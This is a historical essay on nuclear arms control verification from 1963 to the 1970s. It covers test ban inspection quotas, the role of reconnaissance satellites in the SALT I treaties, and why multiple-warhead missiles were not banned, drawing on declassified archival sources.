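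The American inspection quota did not follow directly from the seismology. In January 1963, Soviet negotiators argued that if the United States could cut its quota in half, the old one could not have had a sound basis. At a White House meeting recorded in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963), Defense Secretary Robert McNamara put the number of suspicious events at about 60 a year. He thought that somewhere between six and ten inspections would make a significant secret test too risky.

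If five of those 60 events were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, seven visits would reach at least one test about 47 per cent of the time, and three visits about 23 per cent. Inspectors would do better than this because they would choose the most suspicious events, but they might also arrive and find nothing. More visits would deter cheating better, but the arithmetic does not show that seven are enough or that three are too few. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

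In April the gap may have narrowed further. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, says Britain and the United States were believed to have offered 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year, although American officials said they had not discussed a specific number. But in July, Khrushchev withdrew his own offer. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* reports him telling US envoy Averell Harriman that he still wanted a comprehensive ban but would not accept any inspections.

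### What the Soviet Union feared

Khrushchev often said that more than three inspections a year would amount to spying. American officials took the worry seriously. Coe and Vaynman quote a top secret US paper from 1963 which concluded that the Soviets were mainly concerned that access to their territory might help the United States find targets for a nuclear strike. According to the paper, Soviet leaders also objected in principle to having a foreign authority they did not control on Soviet soil.

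Better rules could have reduced the risk. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precautions while inspectors were travelling, as long as they could confirm they had reached the right place and examine a limited area. He thought the two sides could also find some arrangement for any suspicious event near a secret defence installation.

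The Soviet Union was more willing to accept instruments than inspectors. In late 1962 it proposed "black boxes", sealed seismic stations that would record automatically, and agreed that foreigners could help install them. In July 1963 Khrushchev refused all inspections but still accepted the boxes. This would make sense if he was mainly worried about what visitors might see, but also if he wanted weaker monitoring. Kennedy's advisers did not think the boxes could replace inspections, because some recorded events would remain ambiguous.

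### The treaty without underground tests

In August 1962, Britain and the United States had already proposed a comprehensive treaty with inspections and, as an alternative, a shorter treaty that avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests. Khrushchev accepted the second approach on 2 July 1963, and for the first time did not also ask for a moratorium on underground tests. Negotiators in Moscow finished the text in ten days.

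The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. It also prohibits any other explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. The treaty does not provide for inspectors, control posts or other verification, because the parties assumed that their national technical means would be enough.

For most of these tests that was reasonable. An explosion in the air produces sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris that aircraft can collect. An explosion at sea produces sound that travels well through water. However, the network that the experts designed in 1958 had no specific means of detecting explosions more than 30 to 50 kilometres up. In 1962, a panel under Paul Nitze, then an assistant secretary of defense, judged that monitoring of the atmosphere and oceans was adequate but that tests in outer space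 would be hard to detect.

The United States signed and ratified a ban on nuclear tests in space before the satellites meant to monitor it were in orbit. It launched the first two, called Vela, in October 1963, about a week after the treaty took effect. They orbited at more than 100,000 kilometres and carried instruments to detect the X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons that a nuclear explosion gives off in space.

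### Whether seismology was the obstacle

The treaty fits the view that seismology's limits kept underground tests out of the ban. Governments banned the tests they could mostly detect from outside and left out the kind for which the United States wanted inspectors. Space is an exception to this pattern, though perhaps a minor one, since a secret test there would have been harder to carry out than one underground. The view is also supported by American behaviour, because the United States cut its demand from 20 inspections to seven as monitoring improved, when a government looking for an excuse would probably have asked for more.

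Barth notes that the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed nuclear weapons, opposed moves towards a ban from the start. Daley, drawing on a history by the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, argues that opponents of a ban used real uncertainty strategically. Decoupling was possible, but opponents could assume that everything would go right for the cheater and treat any remaining risk as unacceptable. In March 1963, Romney told Congress that decoupling could weaken signals by a factor of 200, although the 1959 panel had thought a factor of ten more realistic.

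At least some opponents were sincerely concerned about verification. John McCone, the director of the CIA, argued that the Soviet Union could conduct a useful series of underground tests without being caught. He made this argument in a secret rebuttal written for the White House meeting in February 1963, so he had no public audience to impress.

Monitoring was a much smaller problem for the limited treaty than for a comprehensive ban, yet Teller and John Foster, the director of the Livermore laboratory, still urged the Senate to reject it. Teller said the United States needed atmospheric tests to study the effects of weapons. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, supported the treaty on condition that the government pursued a vigorous programme of underground tests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set a similar condition, and Kennedy agreed to it. The Senate then approved the treaty by 80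 to 19.

If seismologists in 1963 had been able to identify every significant underground test from outside the Soviet Union, Washington would not have needed inspections. Khrushchev said he would accept a comprehensive ban without them, and Kennedy also wanted a ban, so the two leaders would probably have reached an agreement. It is less certain that 67 senators would have approved it. Richards and Zavales think Congress would not have supported a comprehensive ban even if the two sides had agreed on a number of inspections. Better monitoring might have changed some senators' minds, but the Joint Chiefs and the laboratories wanted to continue underground testing whether or not the Soviets could cheat.

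The limits of seismology were a more serious obstacle in the test ban talks than poor monitoring had been in the nuclear talks of 1946, but the evidence does not show that they were the binding constraint. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests to the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, but the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing.

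## 1960 to 1972: satellite photography, the failed freeze and the first missile treaties

The United States was already photographing the Soviet Union from orbit while diplomats argued over how many inspectors could enter the country. CORONA, a satellite that dropped its film back to Earth, had its first success in August 1960. Perry (1977) writes in *Breakout Warning*, a top secret study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, that two successful missions were enough to disprove Soviet claims to be ahead in long-range missiles.

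In 1964 the United States proposed that both sides freeze their nuclear forces under inspection, and the Soviet Union refused. In May 1972 the two countries signed two agreements, known as SALT I, that limited missiles and missile defences without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites. Whether they are right depends on what American satellites could already detect in 1964.

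### What the cameras could see

The United States relied on three main photographic satellites in these years. CORONA searched wide areas, and GAMBIT took close-ups of what CORONA found. HEXAGON, which replaced CORONA, covered even more ground in much finer detail. The figures below come from Perry and from McDonald and Widlake's *Looking Closer and Looking Broader* (2012). The figure for CORONA's final resolution comes from Space From Space's *Declassified satellite programs*. Resolution here means how far apart two objects must be to show up as separate.

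| | CORONA | GAMBIT | HEXAGON |
|---|---|---|---|
| In service | 1960–1972 | 1963–1984 | 1971–1984 |
| Main task | Searching wide areas | Close-ups of chosen targets | Searching wide areas in detail |
| Resolution | About 8 m at first, 3 to 6 m by 1963, 1.8 m at the end | About 75 cm in 1963, 45 to 70 cm by 1970 | About 75 cm |

A single HEXAGON photograph could cover a strip of ground about 560 kilometres wide and 31 kilometres long, more than three times the area of a CORONA photograph. Over its lifetime HEXAGON returned cloud-free pictures of about 80 per cent of its main target area, which was the Soviet Union, China and their allies.

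According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, an early CORONA satellite orbited for about a day before releasing its film, and several more days could pass before analysts in Washington saw the pictures. HEXAGON carried four film capsules and could return about one a week. That was too slow for following a crisis, but the delay mattered much less for counting missile silos, because Perry estimates that a country needed four to eight years to develop and deploy a new intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM).

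New silos were easy to spot because building them meant digging up a lot of land. Missile submarines were large, came from a few shipyards, and had a fixed number of launch tubes. The radars that guided missile defences were also large and took a long time to build. Once they were switched on, other American satellites could pick up their signals.

Cameras could not see missiles in warehouses or warheads in bunkers, and a missile did not need a silo until someone wanted to fire it. Missiles on mobile launchers were also a problem because they could move between photographs. In 1967 American officials widely assumed that nobody could reliably identify and count mobile launchers. Perry thought intercepted communications, defectors and spies were probably the only ways to get early warning of missile production or crew training.

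### From missiles to launchers

The 1964 proposal would have held both countries' long-range and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences at their existing levels. The United States asked for extensive inspections on Soviet territory to check compliance. The Soviet Union refused, although it had itself once proposed inspecting declared missiles and the factories that made them. Coe and Vaynman presume it made that proposal because it wanted to be able to catch American cheating.

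American officials also had doubts about inspection. One senior official later said that checking each other's inventories was no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians. Records of a 1964 meeting show officials worrying that inspectors might learn about American warheads and the decoys that helped them get past missile defences. They concluded that inspections of the relevant factories were not in the American interest, but that without further observation they could not tell whether the Soviet Union was complying. Because these discussions were internal, the concern about secrecy was probably sincere. That concern also suggests that the United States did not much want the Soviet Union to accept its offer.

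SALT I avoided the problem by counting launchers. Its five-year Interim Agreement on offensive weapons barred both sides from starting to build new fixed launchers for ICBMs and capped launch tubes on submarines. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had no end date, limited defences against missiles.

| | 1964 freeze proposal | Interim Agreement (1972) | ABM Treaty (1972) |
|---|---|---|---|
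| What it limited | Missiles, bombers and missile defences | Fixed ICBM launchers, submarine launchers and missile submarines | Defence sites, interceptors, their launchers and radars |
| Limits | Existing levels | ICBM launchers: 1,054 American and about 1,600 Soviet. Submarine launchers: up to 710 American and 950 Soviet | Two sites each, with up to 100 interceptors at each site |
| Monitoring | Extensive on-site inspections | National technical means | National technical means |

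The ceilings on submarine launchers were higher than the number each side already had, but a country could reach its ceiling only by retiring older launchers. The ABM Treaty allowed one site to protect the capital and one to protect a field of ICBMs. It banned missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers.

The Interim Agreement limited missile launchers, but not how many missiles a country could make and store. Limiting launchers was a reasonable substitute for limiting missiles, because a missile without a launcher, like a warhead in storage, was of little use in a surprise attack. The agreement also set few limits on the missiles' quality and none on MIRVs, which put several separately aimed warheads on one missile.

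This shift from missiles to launchers is good evidence that verification affected what governments limited, but verification does not explain everything they left out. The Interim Agreement did not cover bombers, even though officials had assumed in 1967 that satellites could count them well enough to verify a limit.

### How Washington gave up inspections

The American position began to change soon after the freeze proposal. In 1965 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency first argued that satellites could adequately verify limits on the numbers and kinds of missile launchers. By 1967 President Johnson had accepted this as a basis for informal discussions with the Soviet leadership, although the CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had not yet agreed.

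Perry describes three objections that the Joint Chiefs raised in the spring of 1968:

- Monitoring a treaty would take satellites away from other work on Soviet threats.
- Nobody could prove that the United States would detect a violation early enough to respond.
- An accusation based only on satellite photographs would compromise the American collection system.

The CIA's estimates were becoming more confident. A 1968 intelligence report stated flatly that the Soviet Union had established no new ICBM complexes in the past year. The analysts were willing to say this because they believed CORONA would have photographed any that existed. This was a stronger claim than a count of known silos, because it treated the lack of new complexes in the photographs as evidence that none had been built.

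In August 1968 the National Security Council accepted reliance on national technical means, but it still wanted negotiators to ask for inspections when a site looked suspicious or when photographs could not show what a weapon could do. During the talks in 1970, the Soviet Union rejected every proposal for mandatory inspections. It would discuss only a clause that let either side ask to visit a site and let the host refuse. The United States went ahead without inspections.

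The United States insisted on inspections in 1964 but signed the first missile treaties without them in 1972. This was a real concession, and satellites made it possible. Internal records show that officials came to accept satellites as a substitute for inspections in the intervening years.

The ABM Treaty was a harder test of verification technology. A new defence site would be easy to see, but some American defence specialists feared that the Soviet Union could upgrade its SA-5 anti-aircraft missile to shoot down ballistic missiles. Intelligence analysts thought this made little sense. Years of intelligence collection had not settled the question, but the dispute eased in June 1970, when a Soviet official in the talks confirmed that an upgrade would mean replacing virtually every component of the system.

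The treaty dealt with the remaining risk by restricting tests and the power of certain radars. The United States also listed actions it would treat as testing an anti-aircraft missile "in an ABM mode", such as firing it at an incoming ballistic missile warhead. General Lew Allen, who ran several American satellite programmes, warned in August 1972 that a defence disguised as an anti-aircraft system would be hard to identify. Photographs would help little, and the Soviet Union could withhold the radio data that missiles normally sent back during tests.

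### What the treaties protected

Both agreements protected national technical means, but neither defined the term or mentioned satellites. Article XII of the ABM Treaty required each side to use its own national technical means "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law", and barred each from interfering with the other's when they were used that way. It also banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification, but did not require changes to "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". For example, a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could go on doing so, but could not put up a new roof to hide extra submarines. The Interim Agreement contained nearly identical language.

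The vagueness suited both governments. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the American satellites, did not want Washington to admit that they existed. In 1969 the head of NASA, Thomas Paine, suggested building a separate satellite that both countries could acknowledge and use only for verification, but the government rejected the idea. Officials therefore had to persuade Congress and the public that the United States could check Soviet compliance, but they could not explain how.

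The Soviet Union had long maintained that espionage from space was illegal. When negotiators discussed the meaning of "national technical means" in 1970, Soviet officials said informally that the term did not include espionage. They gave the example of the U-2, an American spy plane that the Soviet Union had shot down in 1960. The Americans did not ask why satellite photography did not count as espionage when the U-2's photography did.

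A simple explanation for why the Soviet Union accepted American satellites is that it had satellites of its own, and an American account of the talks in late 1970 notes its wish to protect them. Perry suggests a more complicated explanation, that Soviet officials may have thought satellite photographs were much worse than the U-2's, and so accepted the satellites partly because they did not know how much detail they could photograph. By 1970 GAMBIT's photographs were about as good as the U-2's, while the best Soviet satellites apparently had a resolution of 1.75 to 2 metres. But Perry had no Soviet documents to show what Soviet officials believed.

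American lawyers and officials disagreed about how much protection the clauses gave. In early 1972 the United States planned to add a statement that neither side would have to change how it currently used its national technical means. The Soviet delegation had agreed to stay silent, but in February it said it would respond that Article XII was sufficient on its own. The Joint Chiefs still wanted agreed wording that current practices were legal, while the CIA and the State Department preferred no formal statement. An NRO officer speculated that the Soviet Union might later challenge American satellites if there was no such statement.

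In *Breakout -- Part I*, a 1977 draft for the arms control agency, Harris argues that the protection was narrow because the clauses covered satellites only while they were checking compliance with the agreements. The same satellite might also locate targets for a nuclear attack, and the Soviet Union could argue that it was free to interfere with that work. The ban on concealment was similarly limited, since it did not stop either side from hiding a weapon that the agreements did not regulate.

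Harris's draft also rejects the idea that the Soviet Union had tacitly accepted satellite photography. Nikita Khrushchev reportedly said in 1963 that satellites could be used to inspect disarmament, but Soviet legal writers had reserved the right to object to spying. This seems a fair reading of the legal record, but it gives too little weight to behaviour. By the draft's own account, both countries' photographic satellites had operated unimpeded for about 14 years. The Soviet Union tested anti-satellite weapons in October 1970, but the NRO found no sign of interference with its own satellites at that time.

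Secrecy also made the clauses harder to enforce. A Soviet missile defence radar near Moscow once directed its beam at an American satellite that was collecting radio signals. The State Department wanted to protest this as interference. The NRO objected because a protest would have revealed that the satellite had collected data from the radar.

### Whether satellites made the difference

Coe and Vaynman's online appendix misdates SALT I to 1979, the year of SALT II. It therefore places SALT I fifteen years after the freeze talks and concludes that what changed in between was the launch of American spy satellites. The actual gap was eight years, and the CORONA and GAMBIT satellites were both flying before the United States proposed the freeze. The argument holds only if satellites became good enough for verification between 1964 and 1972.

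GAMBIT's early record is evidence for this weaker claim. McDonald and Widlake report that most of its first 14 missions, which ran through 1964, produced little useful intelligence. The first photographed only three targets. After engineers fixed a series of faults, 15 of the final 17 missions of that early model each photographed more than 1,000 targets. A government could reasonably have refused to rely on GAMBIT in 1964 and accepted it a few years later.

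However, the United States could already count Soviet missiles fairly well. Perry writes that even the missions of 1960 and 1961 showed how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had and where they were. By 1964 the United States knew that Soviet missile and bomber forces were far behind its own in numbers and quality. Counting a force once is easier than detecting secret additions to it. Still, part of the trouble in 1964 was the decision to limit missiles, which required inspectors, instead of launchers, which satellites could already see. The arms control agency recommended limits on launchers only a year later, long before HEXAGON flew.

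Soviet inferiority was a more basic obstacle. A freeze at existing levels would have made it permanent, and Perry concludes that the proposal therefore had no real chance of acceptance. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge the problem in a footnote, but it deserves more weight. The Soviet Union spent the following years building ICBMs and by 1972 had more launchers than the United States. The Interim Agreement preserved that lead, although the United States had more bombers and was ahead in MIRVs.

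With its 1972 satellites in 1964, the United States could have dropped its demand for inspections, but the Soviet Union would still have had to accept a much smaller force. Verification was therefore not the binding constraint on the freeze, by the definition used here.

If American satellites had not improved after 1964, the United States probably would not have signed the Interim Agreement in 1972. By then the Soviet Union had caught up and both governments wanted an agreement, but the Soviets still refused inspections. In 1968 the Joint Chiefs had doubted that even satellites much better than those of 1964 were enough to verify one. Satellites were probably necessary for an agreement on offensive missiles, but not sufficient.

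The ABM Treaty owed more to money and domestic politics. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes how Johnson wanted to avoid a costly race in missile defences but feared that conservatives would punish him for holding back alone. The Soviet Union at first rejected his proposal for talks. President Nixon then planned Safeguard, a system with a dozen sites. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over funding its first phase, and the vice-president broke the tie.

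Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had wanted all 12 sites. After the vote he supported a strict limit, because Congress was unlikely to pay for many American sites and a treaty would at least hold the Soviet Union to the same level. When the United States proposed low limits in April 1970, the Soviet Union immediately accepted them in principle. Almost two years later, the two sides were still arguing about the wording on national technical means. This fits the political account well, because both sides were willing to accept a limit before they had settled the details of verification.

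The Pentagon was also willing to accept weaker verification to preserve its options on missile defence. Supporters of a total ban on missile defences pointed out that it would be easier to verify, since any test would be a violation. Laird and other officials opposed a total ban because they wanted to keep testing and perhaps deploy a better system later, and they accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating in return. They also helped to secure a right of withdrawal, which the United States used in 2002.

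Détente, the easing of US–Soviet relations, came in the same years as better satellites, so their effects are hard to separate. The delay after August 1968 is a small test of the effect of politics alone. The National Security Council had just accepted reliance on national technical means when the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and Johnson put off the talks, which began only in November 1969, under a new president. American satellites had not become worse by then, so politics accounts for at least this delay. Détente may also have made satellites safer to rely on. Perry thought that if the Soviet Union stopped them from operating, it would be openly abandoning détente.

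### What the talks did for the satellites

The SALT talks also influenced which satellites the United States built. According to the NRO, the CIA's first ideas for HEXAGON date from 1964, before the talks began. In spring 1969 the Nixon administration cancelled the programme to save money. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, objected, and Roland Inlow, a CIA official, wrote a series of papers arguing that the American proposals for SALT all assumed HEXAGON would be available.

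Nixon reversed the decision to cancel HEXAGON and instead cancelled the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, a planned Air Force space station whose camera, according to CIA studies, would have taken blurred pictures. The Budget Bureau tried again to cancel HEXAGON in November 1969, but by then the talks had begun and the intelligence agencies agreed that they needed it. This account comes from a CIA history, and HEXAGON was a CIA programme, so the history may exaggerate how much the agency's arguments mattered. The order of events still suggests that the prospect of a treaty helped secure funding for the means of monitoring it.

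It is less clear that the treaty needed HEXAGON. The satellite went far over budget, and CIA auditors later speculated that the government might have chosen to improve CORONA instead if it had known the final cost. Perry also thought an improved CORONA could have done much of the same work for considerably less. According to Perry, as of 1977 the United States had never designed a reconnaissance satellite specifically to verify a treaty.

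Officials at the NRO, which ran the satellites, were less confident in them than the treaty negotiators were. In January 1971 an NRO officer wrote that the agency's representative needed to "temper the optimism which all parties seem to evidence" about its systems. The next month another complained that other agencies had been speaking for the NRO about what it could verify. These warnings are fairly credible because they were private and the NRO had little to gain by understating its abilities, although it may have wanted to avoid blame for a missed violation. In a 1972 speech honouring CORONA, Helms called photographic satellites the primary means of verifying SALT, but privately he was reportedly worried that the Soviet Union could fool them with elaborate deceptions.

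Monitoring turned out to cost less than the NRO had feared. In October 1969 it was planning four HEXAGON and four GAMBIT missions a year. In the worst case, it estimated, SALT would require six of each:

- Two more HEXAGON missions would cost an extra $96 million a year on average, mainly to search built-up areas twice every six months for mobile missile defences.
- Two more GAMBIT missions would cost an extra $48 million, mainly to photograph naval weapons every two months.
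- One to four more small satellites for intercepting radar signals would cost an extra $8 million to $28 million.

The NRO never needed the larger number of photographic missions. It launched three HEXAGON satellites a year in 1972 and 1973 and two a year in 1974 and 1975. GAMBIT launches fell from four in 1972 to two in 1975. The satellites were improving and their missions were getting longer, so each launch produced more. The final treaties were also easier to monitor than some options the NRO had considered, and most of the monitoring overlapped with ordinary intelligence collection.

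The Space Review reports that the NRO's budget stayed roughly flat in the first half of the 1970s. It rose substantially only late in the decade, when the agency's director, Hans Mark, sought large new programmes and justified them as essential for verifying SALT.

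## 1968 to 1979: why multiple warheads were not banned

SALT I capped missile launchers but set no limit on MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), the separately aimed warheads that let one missile strike several targets. The United States first tested them on 16 August 1968, and the Soviet Union began deploying its own in 1974. In between, each government proposed a ban that the other turned down, and Washington blamed the failure on verification. Verifying a ban was a real technical problem, but it was much easier before a country had finished testing than afterwards.

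### One missile, several targets

A missile with a single warhead burns its engines for a few minutes and then releases the warhead, which coasts through space and lands about half an hour after launch. A MIRVed missile carries its warheads on a small manoeuvring stage, usually called a bus. After the main engines burn out, the bus turns, adjusts its speed and releases the first warhead. It then changes course slightly for the next target and releases another. Small changes are enough because the warheads still have thousands of kilometres to travel. At intercontinental range, a sideways push of 10 metres per second moves the point of impact by roughly 10 kilometres.

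An older design, the multiple re-entry vehicle (MRV), also carries several warheads but cannot aim them separately, so they fall in a group around one target.

A satellite photograph of a silo does not show how many warheads the missile carries. The missile stands under a heavy lid, and a cover over its nose hides the warheads even when the lid is open. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016), a study of the American archives, cites a US intelligence estimate of July 1968 in which analysts expected to detect flight tests of MIRVs but not to be able to tell which deployed missiles carried them.

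Hidden warheads mattered because they could make a first strike worthwhile. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would use up its whole force to destroy half of the other side's missiles. With eight warheads per missile, it could attack all 1,000 silos with 250 missiles and keep the other 750. In 1969 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency predicted that the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its large SS-9 missiles by 1978. Four hundred SS-9s would then carry 3,200 warheads, about three for every American ICBM.

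### What flight tests reveal

No government would want to rely on an untested bus, and long-range missile tests are hard to hide. The Space Review describes how the United States watched Soviet tests from ground stations around the Soviet Union, and from ships and aircraft beneath the path of the incoming warheads. Radar can track each object as it separates and falls. A missile under test also transmits telemetry, which is radio data for its engineers about things like acceleration and engine performance. Anyone who intercepts and decodes this data may be able to see a small engine firing again between releases, which is a sign of a bus.

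American officials learned a good deal about the SS-9 from tests over the Pacific. In April 1969, they put its range with three warheads at 4,700 nautical miles or more, according to a report by Defense Secretary Melvin Laird in the State Department's published records. That was enough to reach five or six of the US Minuteman missile wings, but not the big cities on the American coasts. It was harder to tell whether the SS-9 could aim its three warheads separately. *Special SALT Brief Notes* (1972), US briefing notes from May of that year, describes the Soviet weapons as MRVs.

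Perez's *The Technological Consequences of a MIRV Flight Ban* summarises what an American panel concluded in July 1969 about banning the tests. To leave few loopholes, a ban would have to cover every missile with more than one warhead, including MRVs, as well as manoeuvrable warheads, the bus, and decoys and similar devices designed to work inside the atmosphere. Other measures would make monitoring easier but were not essential. Each side could test only on agreed ranges and at times announced beforehand, keep transmitting telemetry, and stop putting several payloads into orbit in one launch.

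The panel thought a ban had to come early, because once the Soviet Union had developed MIRVs, the panel saw little prospect of finding out how many missiles carried them without "highly intrusive on-site inspections". Perez thought it would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, for the United States to deploy MIRVs in secret, and that the Soviets would know this. But the Soviets might not believe that American MIRVs were still too inaccurate to destroy silos.

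By June 1969 the United States had flown seven Minuteman missiles with MIRVs. It planned 21 more flights over the next year and, according to Kieninger, finished testing in the summer of 1970. From then on, a test ban would have kept only the Soviet Union from developing MIRVs. The Soviets did not start testing theirs until the summer of 1973, so for about three more years the United States could still have verified their compliance with such a ban. Members of Congress knew that time was short. After hearings in July and August 1969, the House Subcommittee on National Security Policy and Scientific Developments devoted part of its report to the "point of no return" on MIRVs.

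### Satellites that resembled the weapon

One of the optional measures, a ban on releasing several objects in space, would make it harder to develop a bus under cover of a satellite launch. But it caused a problem for the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), because it would also cover the film capsules that NRO satellites released, two from each CORONA and GAMBIT satellite and four from each planned HEXAGON.

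The National Reconnaissance Office's *Impact of Collateral MIRV Test Bans on Satellite Intelligence Collection Systems* (1969) describes an effort with the Joint Chiefs' staff to find a more precise definition. The Space Review reports that the effort failed. Film capsules slow down high in the atmosphere, while missile warheads usually keep much more of their speed, but a tester could give a dummy warhead almost any drag or weight. Both kinds of object could also have small rockets, and the time and place of release did not distinguish them either.

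A ban on manoeuvring in space would have been a smaller problem, but it would still have affected CORONA and GAMBIT, which both used engines to adjust their orbits. Accepting existing satellites and challenging only changes in how they operated would not have helped either. An NRO officer pointed out that the Soviets would then have had grounds to object to the first HEXAGON, because it would release more capsules than its predecessors.

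This objection was sincere, and the office that made it in secret was protecting its own satellites. But Perez had described the measure it opposed as useful rather than essential. The United States could have dropped that measure and still banned tests of MIRVs on missiles.

The dispute over telemetry was more important, because monitors could learn much less from a test if the other side hid the data its missile transmitted. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Meeting of the Verification Group Principals* (1969) records an argument about whether to ban hiding this data. Carl Duckett of the CIA explained how a ban would work, and David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, replied that it was infeasible. The officials agreed only that they needed a new definition.

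### The two offers

Early in 1970 the Nixon administration still had no agreed position on MIRVs. *Preferred Limitations in SALT* (Spiers, 1970), a State Department memorandum, argued that a MIRV ban with very low levels of missile defence would best serve American security. In March, *National Security Decision Memorandum 49* (Kissinger, 1970) passed on President Nixon's order for four detailed options, only one of which banned MIRVs. By Kieninger's account, Nixon grew bored with the discussion and let Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, choose.

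There was also strong pressure from Congress. The Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution by Senator Edward Brooke that called for an immediate halt to the deployment of offensive and defensive weapons. In April each side put forward a proposal that included a ban on MIRVs:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
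| On-site inspection | Required | None |

The American offer would have stopped the Soviet Union before it had tested a single MIRV. The United States had already done much of its testing and could have kept making and storing MIRVs. If the agreement had collapsed, it could have deployed them quickly, while the Soviets would have had to start from the beginning. The Soviets would also have had to let inspectors examine their missiles, which they had refused to do throughout the talks.

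The Soviet offer would have kept American MIRVs out of service while the Soviet Union tested its own and caught up. It would also have banned the activities that were hardest to see from outside, so once the Soviets had finished testing, the United States would have had no good way to tell whether they were secretly deploying MIRVs.

The 1972 briefing notes blame the Soviet Union for the failure. According to them, the United States wanted to limit testing and deployment, "essentially the most verifiable activities", while the Soviets wanted to limit production and deployment, which were "essentially unverifiable". The notes are right that a ban without a limit on tests would have been very hard to check, but both sides wanted to limit deployment, so their offers differed on testing and production.

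An obvious compromise was to combine them, by banning tests, production and deployment and relying on each side's own monitoring of the tests. The president's General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament recommended something close to this on 1 December 1970. Its chairman was John McCloy, and its members included the former secretary of state Dean Rusk and the physicist John Wheeler. The committee had already concluded that inspections would be of "very doubtful value" in increasing American confidence that the Soviets were observing a ban. It pointed out that the United States had never proposed a ban without inspections.

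### Whether anyone meant them

Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger designed the American offer to satisfy Congress and to fail in Moscow. He quotes neither man stating that purpose, so this is an inference, but a lot of evidence supports it. In October 1969 Nixon told Kissinger that MIRVs were the only issue on which "we really want to hold the line". He had also forbidden Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, to present a plan called "Stop Where We Are", which would have banned MIRVs and missile defences.

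The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* from June 1969 show that Nixon saw inspection as a bargaining chip. He advised raising it, adding "if you give it away get something for it". He was speaking about the talks in general, and the United States did not give up its demand for inspection in the case of MIRVs.

The United States also had a technical reason to ask for inspections, since the 1969 panel had said that only inspections would reveal deployed MIRVs once testing was complete. But in April 1970 the Soviets had not begun testing MIRVs. According to Kieninger, Kissinger's scientific advisers agreed with the McCloy committee that American intelligence could safely monitor a ban without inspectors. A government that wanted a ban and was worried only about cheating could have taken this advice and dropped the demand for inspections.

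It is harder to tell whether the Soviets were serious. They had not mentioned MIRVs in the first round of talks in late 1969, though Smith thought they might have expected Congress to force the Americans to raise the subject. They repeated their proposal in November 1970, and the McCloy committee took this as a sign a deal was still possible. Kissinger (1970) replied to McCloy on 24 December that the Soviet delegation had been "extremely coy" when the Americans probed it, and that the proposal seemed to be a formality. Kissinger had his own reasons to play the proposal down. Kieninger's sources are American, so they are not enough to establish what Moscow would have accepted. The Soviets could have made the same offer only for propaganda, since they could be fairly sure the United States would refuse.

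### What the United States wanted from MIRVs

The United States developed MIRVs partly in response to Soviet work on a missile defence system around Moscow, because several warheads per missile could overwhelm the interceptors. President Johnson authorised the programme in January 1965. On this reasoning, the ABM Treaty's strict limits on missile defence should have removed much of the need for MIRVs, but the United States continued to deploy them afterwards.

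In July 1970 Packard wrote to Kissinger that it would be "easier for us to defend our MIRV before Congress" if the Soviets kept a defence around Moscow. He was using Soviet missile defence as an argument for a weapon the Pentagon wanted anyway. In June 1969 Laird accepted that a MIRV ban was in the American interest. By September he opposed one on verification grounds, though his concern was about missile defence, where the United States could not reliably monitor Soviet work.

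The American lead in MIRVs better explains why they were not banned. According to the 1972 briefing notes, the United States "had no ongoing program but MIRV". It had no plans for more land-based missiles, and its next submarine missile was not due until the 1980s, while Soviet forces were growing. MIRVs were a cheap way to make up the difference. Kieninger cites a June 1972 letter in which Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, calculated that the 1,710 American missiles under SALT I would carry about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 on the Soviet side. The same month, Kissinger told senators that the United States would keep its lead in warheads for the life of the agreement even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. Because the administration expected to keep this lead, it had reason to refuse a ban however well it could monitor one.

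The Joint Chiefs of Staff had opposed a ban since before Nixon took office. In 1967 they insisted that only inspections could verify a ban on tests, although the available evidence suggested that satellites could do it. In June 1969 they objected that a moratorium "implies trust" in an unpredictable adversary. At the September 1969 meeting where Packard argued with Duckett, Kissinger asked, "Why don't we want a test ban?" Packard answered that it would stop the United States but not the Soviet Union, because Congress would never pay for secret American tests. The NRO's account of this exchange is second-hand. If it is accurate, Packard assumed that the Soviets could test without being detected, although the 1968 intelligence estimate had concluded that the United States could detect secret tests.

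Some officials had private doubts about verification. In October 1972 an NRO officer wrote that a MIRV ban was among the limits that were "difficult to verify today". By then the United States had been deploying MIRVs for some time, so a ban could no longer keep them from being deployed, as it might have in 1969.

Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that at the National Security Council's meeting of 8 April 1970, the departments used the same facts to reach radically different conclusions. They had also disagreed in July 1969, when, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*, the arms control agency and the State Department favoured a comprehensive proposal, while the Joint Chiefs and a Pentagon office preferred a limited one. Despite these divisions, the decision remained with Nixon and Kissinger, who chose to keep MIRVs.

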